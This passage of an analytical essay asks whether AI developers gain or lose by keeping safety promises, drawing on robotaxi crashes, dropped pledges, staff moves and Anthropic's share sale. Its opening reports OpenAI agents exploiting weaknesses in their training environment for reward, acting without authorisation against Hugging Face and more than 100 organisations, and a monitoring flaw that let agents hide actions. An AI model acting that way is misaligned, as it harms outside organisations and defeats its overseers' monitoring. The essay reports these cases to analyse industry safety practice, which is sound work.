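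The incident may have been partly avoidable. OpenAI had warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools weren't working, and some received rewards for it. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools.

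OpenAI then had to immediately halt research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it checked them one by one to decide which could safely resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was partly a response to the incident and partly to the concerns about Astra. OpenAI also began reviewing its models' past activity, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, Reuters reported. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

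To estimate roughly whether OpenAI saved any time by doing without full monitoring, suppose that computing power limits a company's progress and monitoring adds 20% to the computing power its work needs. Ten weeks of work then takes 12 weeks, or 20 weeks of work takes 22 if only half of it needs monitoring. A two-week pause therefore cancels out the time saved by skipping monitoring for about three to five months. OpenAI probably lost more than two weeks in all, and it now has to run the monitoring as well.

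This assumes that monitoring would have prevented the incident, which is uncertain. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

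OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within about two months of the incident and was still near the front of the race in November. As in the 30-step example, a fast developer can survive setbacks that only delay it. Accidents like this one may therefore not remove careless developers from the race, though a more serious accident could.

### Robotaxis

Driverless taxi companies have been in a longer race, and at least two dropped out after accidents. Uber was in a hurry from the start. In December 2016 it began testing cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona, where one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had an inadequate safety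 culture. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

After the accident, Uber kept its self-driving cars off public roads for about nine months. It never regained its position and sold the programme to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020. The accident contributed to the sale, but so did Uber's heavy losses and the fall in demand for rides during the pandemic.

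Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, lost its chance more abruptly. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo, a sister company of Google, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. That October, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company's cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

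Waymo kept operating and by spring 2025 was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in 2019 that a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car.

Uber and Cruise lost far more time through their accidents than a few months of extra testing would have taken, which supports the view that trustworthiness wins. But Waymo's caution may not explain its success, because it had also started earlier, in 2009, and had a very rich parent company. Carelessness also doesn't fully explain why Uber and Cruise lost, since Cruise's lack of candour with its regulator probably did as much damage as the crash.

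Robotaxis differ from frontier AI in three important ways. A robotaxi company needs a permit, so a state can take its cars off the road in a day, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart training. Witnesses and the police can see a crash on a public street, but the developer's own staff may be the first to learn of an AI accident during training. Robotaxi companies also expand one city at a time over many years, which leaves plenty of time for a careless one to have an accident, while an AI company might need to avoid disaster for only a year or two.

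A crash also tends to set back the company responsible more than its rivals. Waymo went on carrying passengers in San Francisco after Cruise lost its permits. In AI, however, a careful company may choose to slow down because of another company's accident. Amodei thinks every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and he named the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow the whole industry. Anthropic then put off its next model for at least six weeks, three times as long as OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning. Amodei says no incident caused that particular delay. But if careful companies respond to a careless rival's accident by holding themselves to a higher standard, the rival may lose very little ground.

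## What happened when AI companies dropped their promises

Since January 2024, the five best-known American developers have each dropped, loosened or ignored at least one public promise about AI. If doing so helps a company win, these five should have gained ground on rivals that kept similar promises.

The table lists the main cases. Most of the details on military use come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Gallagher describes the case of xAI (now SpaceXAI) in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Neither source is neutral, because the institute campaigns on AI risk and Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The last column compares a company's position in the race at the time with its position in November 2026. The earlier positions are approximate, because leads were short and rankings differed.

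| Date | Promise | What changed | Reason given | Position then → November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI: no "military and warfare" uses | Deleted the ban but kept one on weapons | Adversaries are adopting AI (given later) | First → joint first |
| May 2024 | OpenAI: 20% of computing power for alignment | Disbanded the team that was to use it | Other teams would continue the work | Joint first → joint first |
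| October 2024 | Anthropic: loosen safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" | Could also do so if a rival reached a dangerous capability without similar safeguards | Anthropic would add little extra risk | Near the front → joint first |
| November 2024 | Meta: no military use of its Llama models | Exempted US agencies, defence contractors and close allies | America and its allies need the best tools | Behind → behind |
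| February 2025 | Google: no AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Deleted the pledge | Democracies should lead in AI | Near the front → third |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: fixed safeguards for high-risk models | May adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | The rival's release would change the risks | Joint first → joint first |
| August 2025 | xAI: no release of a model that lies more than half the time on a standard test | Released one that scored 71.9% | The model was only for coding | Near the front → behind |
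| October 2025 | OpenAI: a cap on investors' returns | Replaced it with ordinary shares | The cap suited a world with one dominant AGI project | Joint first → joint first |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: pause if it can't make its models safe enough | Dropped the promise to do so alone | Less careful developers would set the pace | Joint first → joint first |
| By June 2026 | Google and Meta: pause at certain levels of danger | Weakened or voided the pledges, according to the institute | Varies | Google: near the front → third. Meta: behind → behind |

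These promises differ greatly in how much they burden a company. A ban on military customers reduces a company's sales, and a profit cap discourages investors. A promise to pause, or to set aside computing power, directly slows the company's research.

### Bans on military use

OpenAI quietly deleted its ban on military use in January 2024. By the end of the year it was working with Anduril, a defence company, on systems to protect troops from drones. Meta made an exception to its own ban in November 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Google had made the pledge in 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon.

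Dropping these bans doesn't seem to have given any company much of an advantage. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts with the same ceiling of $200 million each. OpenAI and Google had recently dropped their bans, xAI had sought defence work from the start, and Anthropic still had the usage limits that later led the department to drop its models. The money was also small by the standards of the race. The full $200 million is 0.04% of the $500 billion of computing power that Anthropic has since arranged to buy.

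The three companies changed their rules within 13 months of each other, as one would expect if they were responding to the same pressure. But that pressure may have come more from rivalry between states than between companies. OpenAI cited adversaries adopting AI, and Google cited a "complex geopolitical landscape".

### OpenAI's computing pledge and profit cap

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received its 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

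Keeping this promise might not have slowed OpenAI much in the end. The 20% applied only to the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. If its total then grew tenfold, the pledge would take 2% of the new total. If progress were proportional to computing power, that would set OpenAI back about a week a year. Providing the chips when the team wanted them, while they were scarce, would have slowed the company more, but it had until 2027 to deliver. Companies may therefore drop even promises that would hardly slow them down, perhaps because another use of the chips always seems more urgent.

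In 2019 OpenAI set up a company to raise money from investors and capped their profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board and received about 26% of the shares. Altman had said in May that the cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

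The cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously successful. Suppose all the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion:

| Total paid out by OpenAI | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit would receive more with the cap once payouts passed about $1.35 trillion. It gained a surer share of a moderate success by giving up the cap, but lost most of what it would have received if OpenAI won the race outright.

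OpenAI's restructuring, which removed the cap on its investors' returns, is the clearest case of a dropped promise helping a company raise money. The Japanese investor SoftBank had led a funding round of up to $40 billion, and could have put in less if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. But Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had never capped its investors' returns, so the change removed a disadvantage rather than giving OpenAI an edge, and the two companies still shared the lead a year later.

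### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause is the most relevant to the race. In its RSP of September 2023, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Once a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. If it couldn't meet the standard in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined and planned to fill in the details later.

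Anthropic could always loosen its restrictions in an emergency, but GovAI explains that at first this meant only extreme cases, such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could also loosen them if a rival reached, or was about to reach, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it said it would then invest heavily in persuading the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework six months after Anthropic's change. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers think such clauses encourage a race to the bottom, because each company's safeguards come to depend on the least careful rival.

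Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop the ASL-3 safeguards it activated in May 2025, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, agrees. He writes in *Responsible scaling policy v3* that the work needed help from busy people in many departments, who might not have given it priority without the policy. Both accounts come from inside the company. But if they are right, Anthropic kept a promise that took real effort, at what it calls reasonable cost, and still reached the front of the race.

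Anthropic also changed its rules as they began to apply. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to have tests ready for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that the security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), few employees could carry out such a theft, and the main dangers came from elsewhere.

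On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

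The promise was also about to become much harder to keep. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He thinks that meeting the matching security standards by then would have required a pause, potentially of years, or something nearly as burdensome. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that no company could yet protect its models from the most capable state hackers.

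A promise to stop at a certain level of capability gives a company a reason to underestimate its own models. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. On 10 February, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold of being able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, the company replaced that threshold with another, which applies only to AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

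GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, and it still promises to delay development in some situations that depend on what its rivals do. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in others. But the same version loosens a promise first made in February. Anthropic had promised to show the complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and it now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. It said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

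### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky doesn't think dropping the pledge broke a promise. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Before he joined Anthropic, he had helped the evaluators at METR develop the idea of such policies, and he saw the first one as a draft to improve on. A voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He does wish the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

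Critics reply that Anthropic's own staff gave that impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment the company couldn't later back out of. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. In a public exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

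That is a fair reading of his words, but it doesn't answer the critics' main complaint, because Anthropic could change the lines before it reached them. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the promise when deciding how much to support Anthropic. Karnofsky has replied that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what and who made plans because of it.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Habryka accepts that Anthropic reserved the right to change the policy, and he thinks it was right to abandon a pledge that was unworkable for a company with its aims. He objects that Anthropic enjoyed the benefits of a firm promise, such as a good reputation among people worried about AI, without being firmly bound by one.

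Under the old escape clause, Anthropic could have kept its promise until a rival reached a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Instead it dropped the promise while admitting that the situation it feared had not arisen. Its rivals' conduct therefore doesn't seem to have released it under the terms of the promise. Anthropic relied on its general right to amend the policy. The policy allowed this, but it is hard to reconcile with what some employees had reportedly been telling people.

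The law did not prevent this either. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Anthropic complied through the separate, weaker framework that Calvin lists and Gallagher also criticises. The RSP, with its more detailed promises, remained voluntary.

GovAI still prefers an honest change over leaving in place a promise that the company wouldn't have kept. If Anthropic had left the pledge in place and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Mowshowitz agrees that withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it silently later. But he thinks Anthropic will now release its models almost regardless of the safeguards available, and he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The pretraining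 delay that Anthropic announced in November may qualify, depending on how long it lasts and how much it costs.

### A powerful new model in the same month

Anthropic says it had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, the same month it dropped the pledge. The timing alone does not show that breaking the promise put the company ahead.

That can't explain Mythos itself. Developing a frontier model takes months, so Anthropic must have done most of the work under the old policy. It had built one of the world's most capable models before giving up what Gallagher calls the industry's strongest safety commitment.

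The new models might have prompted Anthropic to drop the pledge. The rewrite spared it from having to judge whether they could replace an entry-level researcher and, if so, make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks, as the old policy required. But Karnofsky says that the change was not a response to any new danger and that he wished it had happened much sooner. A complete rewrite that needs the board's approval also takes time, so Anthropic had probably started on it before anyone tested the finished models. Outsiders don't know when in February the models were ready, or which of the people revising the policy had seen what the models could do.

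Anthropic probably did not drop its pledge to sell Mythos sooner, since it held the model back until June. But it could still use Mythos for its own research in the meantime, and the old pledge had covered training new models as well as releasing them. Any benefit from dropping the pledge may therefore appear only in the models after Mythos.

### How companies score on their promises

A table of dropped promises can give too bleak a picture, because broken promises get more news coverage than kept ones. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) more systematically scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour, using a detailed rubric based on the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 54% in the published version of the study. The companies averaged only 17% on protecting their model weights from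 theft. Eleven scored zero on this measure, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

A company could score zero by not disclosing its security practices, even if its security was good. Companies have sound reasons not to describe their defences in public, so these scores reflect openness as well as reliability. The scores also depend heavily on which promises the researchers count. OpenAI has four of the ten entries in the table of dropped promises, but it scored highest on the White House commitments, which did not include promises to pause, limit its profits or refuse military work.

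*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The frameworks scored poorly, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that promises only "appropriate" safeguards can weaken them without visibly breaking its word, so counting broken promises tends to make companies with specific promises look worse.

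Two disputes from February 2026 show how hard it can be to say whether a company has kept even a fairly specific promise:

- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability.
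- Google released an upgrade to its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new risk evaluations after any material improvement. It first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later that it had carried out more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the upgrade had been running on a new model all along.

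Some companies may also save time by doing less than they promised, without changing any policy. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Google released its flagship model weeks before publishing a safety report on it. If OpenAI brought its releases forward by a month or more, it gained more time than it lost to most of the delays of 2026.

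The most recent scores come from the Future of Life Institute. It asked seven experts to grade nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Safety score | Published its own safety framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No |
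| xAI | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No |

These grades cover safety practices in general, not only whether companies keep their promises. The institute also relies mainly on public information and the companies' own answers, which it can't verify.

### Whether dropping promises moved anyone ahead

The three companies with the best safety scores in June also ranked as the three most capable on Artificial Analysis's index in November, in the same order. The four companies with no framework of their own, which had promised least, all ranked below them. If the race mainly rewarded companies for having few commitments, those four should have ranked higher. But success may improve a company's safety score rather than the other way round. A rich company can afford more testers, and a company with more dangerous models has more need of safeguards. The Chinese developers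 also have far fewer advanced chips, which could explain their position regardless of what they had promised.

The companies that dropped promises had mixed results. OpenAI, which has the most entries in the table, went from a clear lead at the start of 2024 to a shared one. Meta opened its models to the military and remained behind. xAI published a limit on dishonesty, released a model that exceeded it a week later, and has since lost ground. Anthropic improved its position most, but it dropped its pledge to pause only after it was already among the leaders.

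OpenAI and Anthropic changed their promises while they were at or near the front of the race, so being behind doesn't seem to be the main reason companies dropped theirs, though it might explain Meta's decisions and perhaps Google's. Companies may fear what their rivals will do next whether they are ahead or behind. Semafor reported that Amodei and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all weakened their pledges to pause despite having different owners and cultures, which looks much more like adaptation than selection.

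This evidence can't rule out selection, however. No developer at the front has kept all its promises, so nobody can compare the companies that dropped theirs with a similar group that didn't. Even with such a group, there would be too few companies to learn much. Suppose three of six equally able companies kept every promise and the other three didn't. Even the clearest possible result, with the three promise-breakers in the first three places, would happen by luck one time in 20.

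It is also too early to judge the effect of dropping the promise that matters most, Anthropic's pledge to pause development. Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had forced a pause, so the change explains little of the company's current position. But if the pledge would have required a year-long halt in 2027, dropping it may still determine whether Anthropic stays in the lead.

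## Whether employees, investors and customers reward kept promises

People who think trust wins the AI race expect a company that drops its promises to lose employees, investors and customers. In 2026 all three groups had plenty of chances to react. They could have rewarded kept promises, the appearance of keeping them, or the company with the best models and the fastest-rising shares.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic attracts people through trust or success, because it scores best on safety and also shares the lead in capability. An engineer might join because she trusts its leaders or because she wants to work on the best models. The most informative cases are therefore those where trust and success don't go together, such as when a leading company has a bad accident or a trusted one drops a pledge.

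### Where researchers choose to work

Two firms have published figures on who hires and keeps technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. The American venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many recruits were still at each company two years after joining. OODA Loop, a technology news site, gives SignalFire's count of engineers hired for each one lost.

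| Company | Joiners per leaver (Zeki) | Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire, 2025) | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 2.7 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 2.2 | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 2.1 | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 1.2 (Google) | 78% |

Anthropic comes first on every measure, but its lead varies widely. Its ratio of joiners to leavers is almost four times OpenAI's in Zeki's figures but only 23% higher in SignalFire's. Zeki and SignalFire counted different kinds of staff over different periods, and both relied on information available from outside the AI companies. DeepMind kept its recruits almost as well as Anthropic did.

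Fast growth also raises a company's ratio of joiners to leavers, even if its employees are as likely to quit as those at a slower-growing company. Suppose two companies each start the year with 100 engineers and lose ten. If one doubles in size, it has hired 110 engineers, or 11 for each leaver. If the other grows by 10%, it has hired 20, or two for each leaver.

But growth doesn't explain all of Anthropic's advantage. Zeki found that the company's technical staff had grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%. If 2025 was a typical year for both, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 4% of its average technical staff that year and OpenAI about 14%. Fortune (2025) reported that SignalFire also found engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to one. OpenAI and DeepMind had more engineers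 to lose, but that probably explains only part of such a large imbalance.

So engineers do seem to prefer Anthropic, but we can't tell why from these figures. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people had recently left the laboratory because of large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had yet to go public. Google's decision to drop its pledge on weapons was not among the reasons they gave. The frustration with Google's place in the race suggests that researchers want to be on the winning side, which helps whichever company is ahead, whether or not it is careful.

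DeepMind may have been hurt by breaking a different kind of promise. Many of its researchers had joined to do open-ended science and publish it. By April 2025 the laboratory had tightened its internal reviews and introduced a six-month embargo on some papers, and Zeki's researchers think this may have weakened one of its main attractions. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". No charter had promised them that this wouldn't happen, but they had taken the job on that understanding, and the change affected their daily work, which breaking a pledge about a future model seldom does.

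OpenAI is the hardest case for the trust argument. It has dropped or loosened more promises than any other company in the previous section's table, including its pledge of computing power to its safety researchers, yet its technical staff has nearly doubled each year. Jan Leike, who co-led that safety team, left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within weeks. His move is a clear example of a company losing talent to a more trusted rival because it broke a promise, but OpenAI hired many times more people than it lost.

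In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, with no obvious effect on recruitment either. In June John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. However, Zeki's ratio for Anthropic covers 2025, so it would not reflect any rise in departures after Anthropic dropped the pledge.

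### How much pay a good employer can save

If staff value a company's promises, they should be willing to work there for less. In the summer of 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. Altman said some of these included signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such sums were. OODA Loop reported that Amodei refused to match Meta's highest offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues.

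Nearly all of Anthropic's technical staff stayed that year, but they had a strong financial reason to, which weakens the evidence that they valued something besides pay. Investors valued the company at $170 billion that summer. At the close of its first day of trading in November 2026, its share price implied a value of roughly $1.7 trillion. An employee's shares would have risen about tenfold, or somewhat less because Anthropic issued new shares in between. Someone who turned down twice the salary elsewhere to keep those shares could easily have made more money by staying. Employees couldn't be sure of this in 2025, but many of them expected AI to become enormously valuable.

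Experiments avoid this problem by varying what people learn about an employer while holding the job constant. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real firm and advertised jobs. Describing the work as socially beneficial brought in 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% pay increase would have attracted. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work.

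Taken at face value, that is a large saving. A trusted laboratory could offer $1 million and compete with a rival offering $1.36 million. It couldn't compete that way with an offer of $10 million, so a good reputation should help much more with ordinary hiring than with the few researchers every laboratory wants. AI companies may also differ less in this respect than the experimental jobs did, because nearly all of them claim to benefit humanity, and an applicant who believes them all has no reason to accept lower pay from any one of them.

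A reputation for doing good can also make staff less careful. List and Momeni (2021) employed more than 3,000 people for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, and found that 20% more shirked their main task when the firm advertised its good works. Other versions of the experiment suggested that people felt entitled to behave a little worse because they had already contributed to something good. An engineer at a safety-minded company might similarly feel that working there is enough of a contribution.

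Neither experiment tested whether applicants reward kept promises. The applicants had only the description in the employer's advertisement to go on, and a dishonest employer could have written the same one, so they rewarded the appearance of responsibility.

### Resignations over safety

Some employees leave when they think a company is acting irresponsibly, and several did so publicly in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training new models, resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the dangers carried on because they expected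 a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The two men seem to have agreed about the facts, but Hubinger stayed, perhaps because he trusted the company's intentions or thought he could do more good inside. A company can keep staff who aren't persuaded that it is safe, and it may be enough that they think it is better than the alternatives.

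Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join the evaluators at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic has avoided an accident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, and argued in an essay in *The Atlantic* that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". Simon (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* that he told National Public Radio that OpenAI's culture was broken. OpenAI replied that it keeps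 strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson complained mainly about how OpenAI works, not about a particular broken promise. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI succeeds by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. If he is right, a company could keep every specific commitment and still be careless.

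Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. This is mostly because the company grew, rather than because people left in large numbers. A workforce that grows by 97% a year becomes nearly 11 times larger in three and a half years, so fewer than one in ten employees could have been there that long even if nobody had left.

Coxon left the industry and Benton went to an independent evaluator, so neither moved to a more careful developer. Their departures hurt Anthropic, the company with the best safety score, and didn't reward any rival for being more trustworthy. If the employees who care most about promises don't trust any of the companies, they can't help the most trustworthy one win.

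In October Yoshua Bengio asked more researchers who put safety first to stop working for frontier developers altogether. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In it, he described how he had once minimised arguments that AI was dangerous so that he could keep doing the work he loved.

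Whether this would make the companies more careful depends on how easily they could replace the people who left. If only a handful of researchers can build good safeguards, losing them might force a company to change its behaviour. But Anthropic was hiring 22 technical staff for each one that left. Suppose that 40 out of 100 employees would object if their company broke an important promise, and 20 of them resign. The objectors fall from 40% of the staff to 25%, even before the company hires replacements, so its leaders would face less opposition the next time. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses their criticism.

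Mikhail Samin's criticism of Anthropic raises doubts about whether employees punish broken promises. He claims in *What could be more topical on the EAF* that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early employees and investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released what it described as frontier models, starting with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, yet its staff retention was the best in the industry. Employees may never have had that impression, may have changed their minds along with the company, or may have liked working for a leader. In any of these cases, Anthropic's reputation for being careful seems to have survived a change that Samin considers a serious breach.

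### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Investors had their best chance to put a price on Anthropic's commitments in November 2026, when the company first sold shares to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people affected by its conduct, and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the founders also holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to shareholders, so the people who bought stock could not outvote the founders on those matters even if they all voted together.

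The warnings in the prospectus were also unusual. Anthropic devoted about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, and told investors that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, and that it could find its models harder to assess as they got better at concealing their aims.

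Anthropic also warned that its safety positions could hurt its business by bringing political backlash, investigations and worse treatment in government contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company said it had spoken out on AI policy and expected to keep doing so.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On the first day, the price rose from the offer price of $83 to as much as $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes were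 at seven-month lows.

Anthropic's IPO is good evidence that a public-benefit structure doesn't prevent a company from raising enormous sums, but it isn't evidence that investors paid extra for one. Since 1980, shares in American companies going public have risen by almost a fifth on average on their first day of trading, so a 17% rise is ordinary. Some investors might still have paid less because of the structure, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested beforehand. A 5% discount would have been worth about $85 billion at the closing price, but nobody could have detected it, because there is no company with the same models but without the commitments to compare Anthropic with.

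The investment data company PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the filing. It thought the filing could move the score anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range in its scorecard, depending on such things as whether the founders had control and whether the trust kept its status. The structure therefore mattered to at least some analysts, and it could lower Anthropic's score by more than it could raise it. PitchBook also liked that Anthropic's structure was simpler than OpenAI's, but simplicity has little to do with whether either company keeps its word.

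### What investors were paying for

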